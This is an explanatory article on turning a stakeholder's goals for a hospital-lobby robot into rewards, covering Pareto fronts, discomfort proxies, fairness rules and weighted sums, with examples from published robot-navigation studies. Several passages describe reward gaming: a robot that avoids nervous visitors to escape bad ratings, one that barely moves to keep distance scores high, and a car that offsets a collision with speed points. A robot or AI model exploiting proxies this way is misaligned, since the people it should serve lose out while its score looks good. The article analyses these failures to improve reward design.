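# Robot objectives that trade users served against discomfort: how they are encoded and where they fail

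## From a stakeholder's goal to a reward the robot maximises

Robots that work among people, in hospitals and shops or on public roads, nearly always have to serve more than one aim. The organisation that runs such a robot wants it to do a lot of useful work without alarming or annoying the people nearby. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes efficiency (how quickly the robot finishes its task) and comfort (usually judged by the distance it keeps from pedestrians) as goals that often conflict.

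A machine cannot act directly on a wish like this. Somebody has to turn it into an *objective*, which is what the designers tell the system to maximise or minimise. An objective can be one number, several numbers, or one number subject to limits. Writing one involves many choices, some of them not technical, as a small example shows.

Suppose a service robot in a hospital lobby answers questions, points people to the registration desk and walks them to the right clinic. Hospitals are already trying such robots. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot at an Italian hospital that can guide patients to treatment, and *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) presents designs for robots that handle check-in, talk to patients in the waiting area and lead them around large buildings. The lobby manager, who is the stakeholder here, wants the robot to help many visitors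 and make few people uncomfortable. The manager probably does not write software. Before the robot starts work, engineers will have to express the manager's goal as numbers a computer can add up.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Its practitioners call the learning system the *agent*; in the lobby, the agent is the software that steers the robot. Time runs in short steps. At each step the agent receives observations (where people are standing, whether someone is speaking to it), picks an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its *policy*. The rewards of a whole run add up to the *return*:

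G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Suppose that a run lasts one hour, and that the robot receives a reward of 1 at each step in which a visitor gets the help they came for and 0 at every other step. An hour in which 17 visitors get help has a return of 17. The next hour, under exactly the same policy, may have a return of 23, because a different crowd comes through the door. Any single return is partly luck. Training therefore aims at the *expected return*, the average over all the hours the policy might meet, each counted in proportion to its probability:

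J(π) = E[G | π]

where π stands for the policy. Many algorithms also discount the future. They multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1, so that at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The lobby example leaves discounting out and simply adds up the hour.

In standard learning algorithms, the agent estimates the expected return from each available action and shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates. This works only if, for any two estimates, one is higher or they are equal, which is always true of single numbers. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a single-number return puts all policies in one complete order, so finding the best policy means maximising expected return.

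In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the user has to define a reward that encourages the desired behaviour. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers commonly do this, with the example of a water reservoir that has a hydroelectric plant. The engineers might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power output at each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers go short of irrigation water. They train the agent, watch what it does, change the numbers and train again until they are satisfied with its behaviour.

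### Two counts and four policies

The lobby manager has two concerns, so we start with two numbers, users served and discomfort events. A discomfort event is one occasion on which the robot makes one person uncomfortable. We assume for now that somebody can count both reliably. The engineers have four candidate policies and know how each performs in an average hour. The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

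| Policy | Users served per hour | Discomfort events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 20 | 2 |
| Moderate | 26 | 10 |
| Brisk | 40 | 18 |

Under Idle, the robot stays parked against a wall. Under Cautious, it mostly waits for visitors to come to it. Under Moderate, it drives up to people who seem lost. Under Brisk, it approaches nearly everyone and takes the shortest path through the crowd.

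The reward is now a *vector*, a list with one entry for each objective. A step in which the robot helps a visitor earns (1, 0), and a step in which it upsets somebody earns (0, −1). The second entry is negative so that higher numbers are better for both objectives. The average total over the hour, or expected return, is (20, −2) for Cautious and (40, −18) for Brisk.

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) trained the driving policy of a simulated truck on a reward with three entries, all measured in money. The first adds the journey's revenue when the truck reaches its target and subtracts the cost of any collision. The second subtracts the driver's cost for each time step, and the third subtracts the cost of the energy used. They note that most reinforcement learning for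 automated driving combines such concerns into a single number from the start.

With vectors, "higher" no longer settles every comparison. One policy *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i. If the engineers proposed a fifth policy that served 18 users and caused 6 discomfort events, Cautious would dominate it, and the manager could strike it off without a thought about which of the two counts matters more. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

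The manager cannot rule out any of the four policies. Users served and discomfort events both rise with every row of the table, so in any pair of rows, the lower one is better on service and the upper one is better on discomfort. All four policies are therefore Pareto-optimal. This includes Idle, which helps nobody, because no other policy reduces discomfort to zero. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the set of such policies the Pareto set and the set of their results the *Pareto front*, which here is the four points (0, 0), (20, −2), (26, −10) and (40, −18).

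The instruction "serve as many as possible and cause as little discomfort as possible" therefore does not determine a policy, because Brisk serves the most people and Idle causes the least discomfort. In the table, moving from Idle to Cautious helps 20 more people an hour but adds 2 discomfort events. Moving from Cautious to Moderate helps 6 more people and adds 8 events, and moving from Moderate to Brisk helps 14 more and adds another 8. No further measurement of the robot could settle whether helping 6 more visitors justifies 8 more discomfort events. The managers of a crowded outpatient department and a psychiatric clinic could look at the same table and sensibly choose different rows.

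Hayes and colleagues call a rule that turns the vector into one number a *utility function*. *Scalarisation* is the more general name for turning several objectives into one. The usual rule is a weighted sum, though designers can also cap one count and maximise the other. Once designers choose a rule that gives every policy one number, they can again rank the policies in a single order and use ordinary training.

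The designer must also decide whether to apply the rule to the average hour or to each hour separately. Two policies may both average 10 discomfort events an hour, one by causing 10 every hour and the other by alternating between hours with none and hours with 20. The difference matters to a manager who must answer for each bad hour, but not to one who thinks in monthly totals. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether one applies the utility function to the average of the returns or to each run's return before averaging. The two methods give the same answer for a weighted sum but can differ for other rules.

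### What a goal must be like to fit into one reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis proposes that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) specifies the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It starts with preferences between *histories*, which are complete records of what happened, and between lotteries over histories. These preferences may belong to a designer who is separate from the agent and may observe more than it does, like the manager in the lobby.

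Four of the conditions come from classical utility theory. Given any two lotteries, the manager must either prefer one or be indifferent between them (completeness). If the manager considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, they must consider A at least as good as C (transitivity). A manager who prefers A to B must prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some odds at which a gamble between A and C is as good as B (continuity).

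Preferences that meet these four conditions already yield a reward of sorts: pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about. The trouble is that this payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends on the latest step alone. Put the same step in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them may shrink by a discount factor that belongs to that step, but it may not change in any other way. Utility then has the form

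u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed in front of it, r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) its discount factor, between 0 and 1. The five conditions together are necessary as well as sufficient.

In the lobby, with no discounting, the fifth condition means that an upset visitor at 9:05 must not change how much better one version of the remaining hour is than another. A manager who minds the tenth upset of the hour more than the first violates this condition. The engineers can still write a reward for that manager, but it must depend on a running count of upsets as well as the latest step.

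### The decisions between the wish and the objective

Before any of this mathematics applies, designers have to decide what to measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes that they list everything the task should achieve, ask why each item matters, and repeat the question for each answer until they find no more basic reason. In the paper's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, while "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" matter because they reduce collisions and passenger discomfort. A clock can measure trip duration in seconds, but there is no direct measure of passenger discomfort, so Shi and Knox use a passenger satisfaction score instead.

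A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about. The crowd-navigation study mentioned at the outset uses a proxy for discomfort, counting each time the robot comes within 0.5 metres of a person without a collision. An *unmeasured interest* is something a person affected by the robot cares about that the objective leaves out. If the objective consists of the two counts in the table, a visitor who doesn't want the whole lobby to hear which clinic she is looking for has an unmeasured interest.

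The designers must also decide whose discomfort to count. Visitors who ask the robot for help are the obvious people to include, but others cross the lobby without wanting anything from it, and receptionists and cleaners spend entire shifts beside it. Observers could record 2 discomfort events or 12 in the same hour, depending on which of these people they include.

The designers then choose a utility function to combine the measures. Shi and Knox add a pruning step before this choice. They argue that where one measured quantity causes another, a measure of the cause can also cover the effect, so the designers can drop the measure of the effect and have fewer terms to balance.

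The last decision is how hard to optimise, and designers often make it without noticing. The manager with the table chooses among four policies that people have already watched in action, whereas a learning algorithm searches a much larger space of behaviours, most of which nobody has seen or thought of. Designers set the extent of that search when they decide which actions the robot may take, how long to train it, and whether to stop at the first acceptable policy or continue as long as the return keeps rising.

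### Objectives that engineers write and objectives that systems learn

The same conversion happens outside reinforcement learning. Many robots plan instead of learning. Several times a second, their software computes a handful of possible paths and takes the one with the lowest *cost*, which is a reward with its sign reversed. An engineer who writes a cost function by hand, with one term for lateness and another for passing close to people, has made all the decisions above. Hand-written rewards have much the same form. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), the robot's reward is a sum of terms for reaching the goal and for considerate behaviour, including one that encourages the robot to yield when a pedestrian crosses its path. Each term has a positive coefficient, which the designers can tune to trade efficiency against social compliance.

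Other systems learn the reward from human judgements. People demonstrate the behaviour they want, or look at two runs and pick the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward that fits those judgements. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) instead uses a language model to supply the reward, to make it easier for people to specify what they want. With these methods, the manager might never see a coefficient, but the designers still choose which features of a run the algorithm can take into account, whose judgements it collects, what mathematical form the reward may have and how long the robot trains on the result. In Shi and Knox's procedure, which mixes the two approaches, people reason their way to the list of measures, and the algorithm then finds the weights from someone's choices between pairs of invented outcomes.

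## Measuring service and discomfort, and deciding whose count

The lobby table depends on being able to count users served and discomfort events. To count users served, the engineers mostly need to define "served". For example, they must decide whether to include a visitor who gets directions from the robot but still ends up at the wrong clinic. Discomfort is harder to count because it is a feeling, and the robot's sensors register only positions, movements and sounds. The engineers also have to decide how to combine the results for different people, since the total can improve while some people do worse.

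### From reasons to a list of measures

The lobby manager might want a robot that keeps clear of the doors, speaks quietly and answers quickly. When the engineers ask why, as Shi and Knox recommend, the manager explains that a robot in the doorway delays and startles people, a loud one lets strangers overhear where a patient is going, and slow answers waste time. The basic objectives are then to save people's time, avoid startling them and protect their privacy. Privacy came up only because the engineers asked why the robot should speak quietly.

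Each basic objective then needs at least one measurable proxy, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable. In their driving example, they measure the cost of a trip in dollars and use peak acceleration or *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a proxy for collisions. They advise splitting an objective into more concrete parts if it has no measurable proxy. If designers cannot observe a proxy during training, they can substitute one of its causes.

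This usually produces more measures than designers want to pay for. To prune them, Shi and Knox draw the measures as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a cost attached to each measure. The designers mark the measures they have to account for and look for the set with the lowest total cost that *covers* them. A measure is covered if it is in the set, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. This means that every path along the arrows from a measure without causes to a marked measure must include a measure in the set. Finding the lowest-cost set is therefore a minimum cut problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

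Suppose the engineers want to measure the discomfort that people report in an exit survey, which costs 10 units to run. They believe this discomfort has three causes: how close the robot passes (2 units to measure), how fast it drives (1) and how loudly it speaks (1). Measuring all three costs 4 units and, if they are right, covers what the survey measures, so they drop the survey. Then a receptionist points out that visitors also hate being overheard, which would cost 12 units to measure. Measuring all four causes would cost 16 units, so the survey is now the cheapest option.

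If the receptionist had said nothing, the algorithm would have returned the 4-unit set as a valid cover. Its guarantee holds only for the graph it receives. Shi and Knox assume that designers can determine the causal links, but they report no experiment with real designers. Their final reward is a weighted sum of the chosen measures, with weights fitted in a later step, so increasing a measure can only raise the reward steadily or lower it steadily unless the designers transform the measure first. If people dislike both a robot that passes too close and one that makes an exaggerated detour, a plain distance term will not reproduce that preference.

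### Ways to measure discomfort

Distance is the most popular stand-in for discomfort. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, a simulator for training robots to move among people, describe the usual form. When the nearest person is closer than a threshold, 0.6 metres by default, the robot receives

α (d − 0.6) Δt

where d is the distance in metres, Δt the length of the time step and α a scaling factor. The result is negative, and it grows as the robot gets closer. The threshold varies from study to study; one common crowd-navigation reward sets it at 0.2 metres. Other researchers use zones. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, record how much of its time a robot spends within 0.45 metres of a person, between 0.45 and 1.2 metres, and in two zones further out, following the anthropologist Edward Hall.

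Measures labelled "comfort" are often distances. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a review of deep reinforcement learning in this field, found separation distance in 30% of studies and comfort or intrusion measures in 27%, but its examples of comfort measures are how often and how closely the robot approaches people. A distance threshold gives the same penalty whether the robot approaches from behind or from the front. It gives no penalty to a robot that drives between two people talking, as long as the robot stays outside the limit.

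Kapoor and colleagues tried to fix this with a neural network, trained on human ratings, that predicts how people would judge the robot's behaviour, from 1 for no disturbance to 0 for extreme disturbance. Its predictions take account of who is talking to whom and who is moving where. The researchers trained one simulated robot with the distance penalty and another with the network's score, then tested each 100 times in each of three increasingly difficult layouts. In the hardest layout, the robot with the learned penalty kept further from people (1.74 metres at the closest point, on average, against 1.38) and reached its goal in 67 steps instead of 162. In the middle layout, the robot with the learned penalty hit a person in 6% of runs and the other robot hit nobody, but the former scored far better on the network's measure of discomfort. The same network had supplied the reward used to train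 that robot, and no people judged the runs to check its scores.

Engineers can also measure how smoothly the robot moves, using its jerk or its changes of heading. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) applies the same idea to the people, whose average acceleration and unnecessary turning should be low when they are comfortable. Both measures would also be low for a visitor who freezes in alarm.

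*Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) measures the discomfort of being fed by a robot using position rather than contact force or jerk. The discomfort cost rises as the arm, the fork or the food strays from a cone that opens outwards from the mouth, and it rises faster above the mouth, where the arm blocks the person's view. The planner weighs this cost against efficiency, the share of the food that ends up inside the mouth. Six volunteers without disabilities took bites of carrot from the robot. They ranked the planner that balanced the two costs above planners that used only one, and they tended to pull back when the arm came from above. Some of the people such a robot is for cannot pull back, and the study included none of them. Because the discomfort cost is based on position, it is the same for a gentle movement and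 a jab along the same path.

A robot can cause discomfort by being late, even when it is nowhere near the person waiting. In *RoboButler*, Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues simulated an office robot that has to find workers and bring them things, such as a sandwich at lunchtime. In their model, frustration stays at zero until the agreed time slot ends, then grows with the delay, faster for less patient workers. Each second of delay counts as two seconds for an important errand and half a second for a trivial one. When frustration reaches 100, the worker gives up on the robot. The best methods produced up to 75% less frustration than rival methods, but the researchers assigned each simulated worker a random tolerance and gave the robot that value, without input from real workers. The model also counts no frustration when the robot arrives on time but interrupts a private conversation, or when it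 enters rooms while looking for someone else.

Surveys are the most direct way to measure discomfort. The human-motion study just mentioned uses the discomfort questions from the Robotic Social Attributes Survey, a standard questionnaire, with a nine-point scale, and invites free comments after each algorithm. But an answer at the end of a run does not show which second was unpleasant, and a learning algorithm may need feedback on millions of steps. Surveys also cover only the people who agree to fill them in.

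### What people report when a robot passes

Distance is a convenient measure, so it matters how well it tracks the comfort people report. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. An operator steered the robot remotely at a constant 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second, but the volunteers believed it drove itself. The volunteers rated their comfort from 1 to 5, and 158 trials gave usable data.

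The researchers calculated the "distance correlation" between comfort and each feature of the robot's motion. This statistic runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 for the tightest relationship, and it detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. The "distance" in its name does not mean physical distance. It was 0.219 for the minimum distance between robot and person and 0.214 for the robot's speed. Even the highest figure, 0.269, does not indicate a strong relationship. That figure was for projected time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the two are closing.

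The same paper tests a rule that a discomfort counter could easily use, which treats a person as comfortable if the robot stays at least 1 metre away. People gave a rating of 3 or lower in 50 of the 145 trials with complete data. The rule caught 35 of those cases and missed 15. It also raised 48 false alarms, where the robot came within a metre and the person gave a 4 or a 5. A lobby robot using this rule would have logged 83 discomfort events, more than half of them for people who said they were comfortable. A score built from six features of the motion cut the false alarms to 31 but missed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable cases. Jafari and colleagues tested both rules on the same trials they used to design them, so both would probably do worse with new people.

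*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compares the remote-controlled robot with an autonomous one that reacts to short times to collision. Both kept roughly a metre away. The autonomous robot was slower near people and left them more time, but the volunteers found the remote-controlled one somewhat more comfortable and much smoother, so something other than distance and speed clearly affected their ratings. The volunteers appear to be the same 32 people, so this is a further finding about them rather than independent confirmation. They had also told the researchers beforehand that they trusted robots fairly well (3.84 out of 5), which won't be true of everyone in a hospital lobby.

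The RESONATE trials had similar results. Trepella and colleagues tested eight versions of a robot's steering software in eight situations, five times each, and the 30 people who walked around the robot rated the runs. In a corridor and at a simple crossing, the versions that kept further away also got better ratings for safety. In a narrow turn, the version that kept the greatest distance (0.83 metres on average) got the lowest overall rating, 2.38 out of 5, while the highest-rated version, at 3.85, came within 0.50 metres. The lowest-rated version often stopped at the corner just as somebody came round it, and it failed to finish four of its five runs. With so few runs per version, most of the differences in ratings could be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference was that people found this version's movements less natural than those of two others.

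Combining many measures does not automatically help. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people animations of 24 real runs, seen from above, and had them rate qualities such as friendliness and smoothness. The researchers sorted the runs into two groups by these ratings, and again by 11 computed measures that included distance, speed and time spent in each zone. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One set of five measures reached 0.54, but the researchers found it by trying all 2,047 possible combinations on the same 24 runs, and a search that large will produce some good matches by chance. The computed measures were worst at capturing smoothness, which seemed to matter a lot in the corridor.

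For the lobby, this favours recording time to collision and some measure of smoothness as well as distance, and running the exit survey often enough to notice when the logged measurements don't match what visitors report.

### Missing, doubled and gameable measures

A set of measures can be faulty even if each one is accurate. The simplest fault is leaving out something that matters. The two counts used in the lobby omit privacy, for example, so a robot that announces "oncology, second floor" to everyone gets the same score as one that shows the directions on its screen.

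Another fault is counting the same event twice. Suppose the manager considers one discomfort event as bad as serving one visitor is good. Subtracting the events from the visitors served gives Brisk 40 − 18 = 22, Cautious 20 − 2 = 18, Moderate 16 and Idle 0, so Brisk wins. Now suppose the robot has two detectors, one for distance and one for sudden braking, and every upsetting encounter sets off both. Brisk falls to 40 − 36 = 4 and Cautious to 20 − 4 = 16, so Cautious wins, even though the manager still considers discomfort just as bad as before.

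Shi and Knox offer their causal graph as a remedy for such redundancy, and it often works, but the algorithm minimises cost rather than redundancy. In the earlier example with four causes, suppose the engineers must also account for passing distance in its own right. The lowest-cost cover is then passing distance plus the survey, at 12 units. Every uncomfortably close pass lowers the reward once through the distance and again through the survey.

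The third fault is that the robot can improve its score on a measure without improving what the measure represents. Suppose the robot asks for a comfort rating only after it has served someone, and ten of its forty visitors are nervous of robots. A robot that serves all forty might collect ten bad ratings. A robot that serves only the thirty relaxed visitors collects none, even if it brushes past six of the nervous ones. If the penalty for a bad rating is larger than the reward for serving a visitor, training will favour the second robot, although nobody intended it to avoid serving nervous people.

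A robot can also score well on distance measures by hardly moving, because it will then seldom intrude on anyone. In the hardest SocNavGym layout, the robot with the distance penalty stayed out of people's personal space in 99.8% of time steps but ran out of time in 53% of runs.

Shi and Knox recommend a diverse set of proxies, chosen so that doing well on all of them requires doing roughly what the stakeholder wanted. In the lobby, the engineers could log close passes for everyone in view, count the people who leave without help, and give the exit survey to visitors the robot never approached. RESONATE similarly collects distances and ratings from failed runs as well as successful ones, because people had to deal with the robot either way, but it computes travel time only from successful runs.

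### Thirty quick visitors and five slow ones

Even a perfect count of users served does not show which users were served. Suppose the robot has 60 minutes. Thirty visitors need 2 minutes each, and five need 6 minutes each, perhaps because they are hard of hearing or speak another language. Serving everyone would take 90 minutes.

If the robot maximises the number served, it helps all thirty quick visitors and none of the slow ones. Each slow visitor takes as long as three quick ones, so including one lowers the total by two. If the robot starts with the slow visitors instead, they take 30 minutes, which leaves time for fifteen quick visitors and a total of 20. The unit of measurement also matters, because both schedules would score 60 if the engineers had counted minutes of help given.

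One alternative to adding up the results for 35 people is to judge a schedule by its worst-off person, an idea often linked with the philosopher John Rawls. Another is the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies everyone's results together, so that a very low result for one person greatly lowers the product. Neither rule helps to compare schedules here if applied directly to who gets served, because at least five people go without help whatever the robot does, so the worst result and the product are always 0.

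The rules start to work when they apply to each person's *chance* of being served, with the robot drawing lots or varying its schedule from day to day. Let p be the chance for each quick visitor and q the chance for each slow one. The expected time must fit into the hour:

60p + 30q ≤ 60

The sum rule maximises 30p + 5q. The worst-off rule maximises the smaller of p and q, which makes p and q equal. The Nash rule maximises p³⁰ × q⁵, which gives all 35 visitors the same expected time, about 1.7 minutes each.

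| Rule | Chance for a quick visitor | Chance for a slow visitor | Expected number served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| Largest Nash product | 86% | 29% | 27.1 |
| Best for the worst-off | 67% | 67% | 23.3 |
| Slow visitors first | 50% | 100% | 20 |

The worst-off rule can greatly reduce the number of people served, though it looks attractive in this table. If one more visitor needs the robot for the full hour, the rule gives everyone a 40% chance of being served, down from 67%, and the expected number served drops to 14.4. Under the Nash rule, a quick visitor's chance falls only from 86% to 83%, but the new visitor's chance is less than 3%, which may be too low to count as a compromise.

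The Nash product has a technical advantage over a sum when the results are scores instead of chances, because some people use the top of a rating scale freely and others never do. Doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every schedule, so the ranking of the schedules stays the same, whereas in a sum it doubles that person's influence. The product does depend on where each person's zero lies, so the designers still have to decide what counts as getting nothing.

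### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four conditions of classical utility theory from the previous section, so a utility function represents them and a lottery's value is its expected utility. It assumes the same of whoever chooses on everyone's behalf, here the manager. It also assumes that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the manager is too.

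The conclusion follows in a few steps. By the last condition, the manager's valuation W can depend only on the list of individual utilities, U₁ to Uₙ. If the robot tosses a coin between two schedules, each person's expected utility is halfway between the values for the two schedules, and so is the manager's. The same holds for any other odds. A function of the list that always behaves in this way must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant:

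W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the manager also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive, but the theorem does not determine how large they are. With equal weights, the robot ignores the slow visitors. If each slow visitor has a weight above 3, the robot serves all of them first. To choose between these weightings, the manager has to compare what help is worth to different people, and the individuals' preferences alone contain no such comparison.

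The main objection, raised by the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, concerns fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal needs and the robot has time to serve only one of them. A sum with equal weights gives the same value to serving Ann, serving Ben and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives each of them a chance. Anyone who agrees must reject the independence condition for the manager, even if it is reasonable for Ann and Ben individually. The two rules in the middle rows of the table also prefer a mixture of schedules to every single schedule in the mixture. No ordinary reward can express that preference, because the expected return of a mixture is never higher than that of its best schedule.

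Defenders of the sum can reply that the outcomes need a fuller description, one that treats "Ben lost a fair draw" and "the robot never considered Ben" as different outcomes, since people may care about the difference. The theorem then still holds, but the engineers have to reward the robot for how it chose as well as for whom it served.

### Bystanders, and users who disagree

Suppose that 5 of Brisk's 18 hourly discomfort events happen to people it is helping and 13 to bystanders, including 8 to the same receptionist. The users get forty answers in return for their discomfort, while the receptionist gets nothing, cannot easily leave, and will be there again tomorrow. The total would still be 18 if eighteen different people had each been startled once.

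The engineers can keep this visible by giving bystanders their own entry, which makes Brisk's result (40, −5, −13), and by recording the largest number of events for any one person. They would need to measure both groups. The walkers in RESONATE and in the corridor trials were bystanders, while the feeding study and RoboButler recorded only the person being served. Averaging can hide the problem again later. The human-motion study reports a "team" productivity that averages the rates at which the person and the robot reach goals, so it stays the same if the robot gains exactly what the person loses.

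Users may also want incompatible things from the robot at the same time. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues consider a home robot whose owner asks for a soda after the owner's nutritionist has told the robot to cut down on the owner's sugar. They list nine possible responses. The robot could wait for the two to agree, pick a preference at random, follow the expert, or look for a compromise such as a glass of water. It could weigh the preferences and follow the stronger, alternate between them in proportion to their weights, or use an optimisation algorithm. It could also discuss the conflict with one person or with everyone. Following the stronger preference resembles Harsanyi's sum, and alternating resembles the lotteries in the table.

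Civit and colleagues tested none of the nine and leave open how each would affect people's trust in the robot. A good answer may also depend on which actions the designers thought to include. If one visitor in the lobby asks the robot to speak up and the next person in the queue asks it to be quiet, any rule for combining their preferences will only set a volume, unless the robot can also take the first visitor elsewhere to talk.

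## Combining objectives with weights

The most common way to turn several measures into one number is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. For the two counts in the lobby, this *weighted sum* is

score = users served − w × discomfort events

The weight w is the number of served visitors that offset one discomfort event. At w = 3, upsetting one more person an hour is worthwhile only if it lets the robot help more than three extra visitors in that hour. To train a robot on this score, engineers give it a reward of 1 each time it helps someone and subtract w each time it upsets someone. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by 100 would not change the ranking of the policies, because the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two numbers.

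### Where the choice changes

The engineers find the weight at which two policies tie by setting their scores equal. Brisk and Cautious tie when 40 − 18w = 20 − 2w, which gives w = 1.25. Cautious and Idle tie when 20 − 2w = 0, which gives w = 10.

| Weight w | Idle | Cautious | Moderate | Brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 21 | **31** |
| 1.25 | 0 | **17.5** | 13.5 | **17.5** |
| 5 | 0 | **10** | −24 | −50 |
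| 12 | **0** | −4 | −94 | −176 |

Brisk wins at any weight below 1.25, Cautious between 1.25 and 10, and Idle above 10. Moderate never wins, although no other policy dominates it.

Because the ranges are wide, the manager doesn't have to name an exact weight. A manager who thinks one upset visitor is as bad as between two and eight unserved ones can choose Cautious. But the robot's behaviour responds unevenly to the weight. Raising w from 1.2 to 1.3 cuts discomfort from 18 events an hour to 2 and halves the number of visitors served, while raising it from 1.3 to 9 changes nothing. Engineers who adjust a weight in small steps may see no effect for many steps and then a very large one.

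Readers can run the same check on published rankings. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* ranks navigation methods by a weighted sum of five scores, with weights of 0.40 for safety, 0.25 for success, 0.15 for comfort, 0.12 for a smooth path and 0.08 for efficiency. In a sparse crowd, the top-ranked method had a discomfort rate of 5.7%, compared with 1.2% for ORCA, an older hand-written method of avoiding collisions. By our calculation, the top-ranked method would stay ahead of ORCA until comfort's weight rose to about 0.45, with the other weights shrinking in proportion.

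### Robots that freeze

With a weight above 10, the lobby robot would park against the wall and stay there, since every policy that involves moving has a negative score. Real navigation software can get stuck in a similar way. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010. Nishimura and Yonetani explain in *L2B* (2020) that once a place is crowded enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

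A robot can start to freeze without any change in its weights. Suppose w is 3 and the lobby fills up, so that each policy serves as many visitors as before but causes four times as many discomfort events. Cautious now scores 20 − 3 × 8 = −4, so Idle has the highest score. The robot therefore stops during busy hours, when visitors may need it most, even though the same weight suited quiet hours.

Nishimura and Yonetani measured how often a simulated robot failed to reach its goal in time, over 500 runs for each crowd size. A robot that could only steer around people ran out of time in 0.2% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 3.2% with 10 and 15.8% with 15. With 20 pedestrians, it ran out of time in 11.6% of runs but also hit someone in 18.4%. The researchers then let the robot beep to ask people to make room, and penalized it for beeping. Timeouts fell to 0.4% or less at every crowd size. Collisions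 halved with 20 pedestrians but nearly doubled with 10 and 15.

The best penalty for beeping depended on the size of the crowd. A lighter penalty made the robot succeed more often with 15 pedestrians but less often with 20, possibly because people in the larger crowd had no room to move away. The simulated pedestrians reacted to the beep as people react to a threat, and the study has no human ratings of the beep. In a hospital lobby, a robot that beeps to get through a queue might avoid freezing but cause more discomfort.

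### Units, time steps and hidden weights

The weight in the lobby example is measured in served visitors per discomfort event, so changing the unit of discomfort changes what the number means. At a weight of 1 per event, Brisk wins, as before. Suppose each event lasts five seconds and the engineers log seconds of discomfort instead. If they keep the weight at 1, now per second, Brisk scores 40 − 90 = −50 and Cautious scores 20 − 10 = 10, so Cautious wins. To keep the original trade-off, they would have to lower the weight to 0.2 per second.

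Time steps cause the same problem. The distance penalty in SocNavGym includes the length of the time step as a factor, so a robot that checks its surroundings twice as often pays half as much each time. Many rewards lack this factor. One common reward for robots in crowds, which the crowd-navigation study uses as its starting point, has these values:

- +1 for reaching the goal
- −0.25 for a collision
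- −0.1 + d/2 for a step in which the nearest person is d metres away, if d is less than 0.2
- 0 for any other step

A robot that nearly touches someone for three steps loses 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 penalty for hitting them. However, a collision also ends the run, so the robot can no longer earn the goal reward. If the engineers doubled the number of steps per second, the penalty for the same close pass would rise to 0.6, while the collision penalty would stay at 0.25.

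Rewards for driving often combine points given at every time step with penalties for single events. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rewards from ten research papers in a common format. One of them, for a simulated car at a roundabout, gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. The car can therefore offset a collision with about a fifth of a second of driving.

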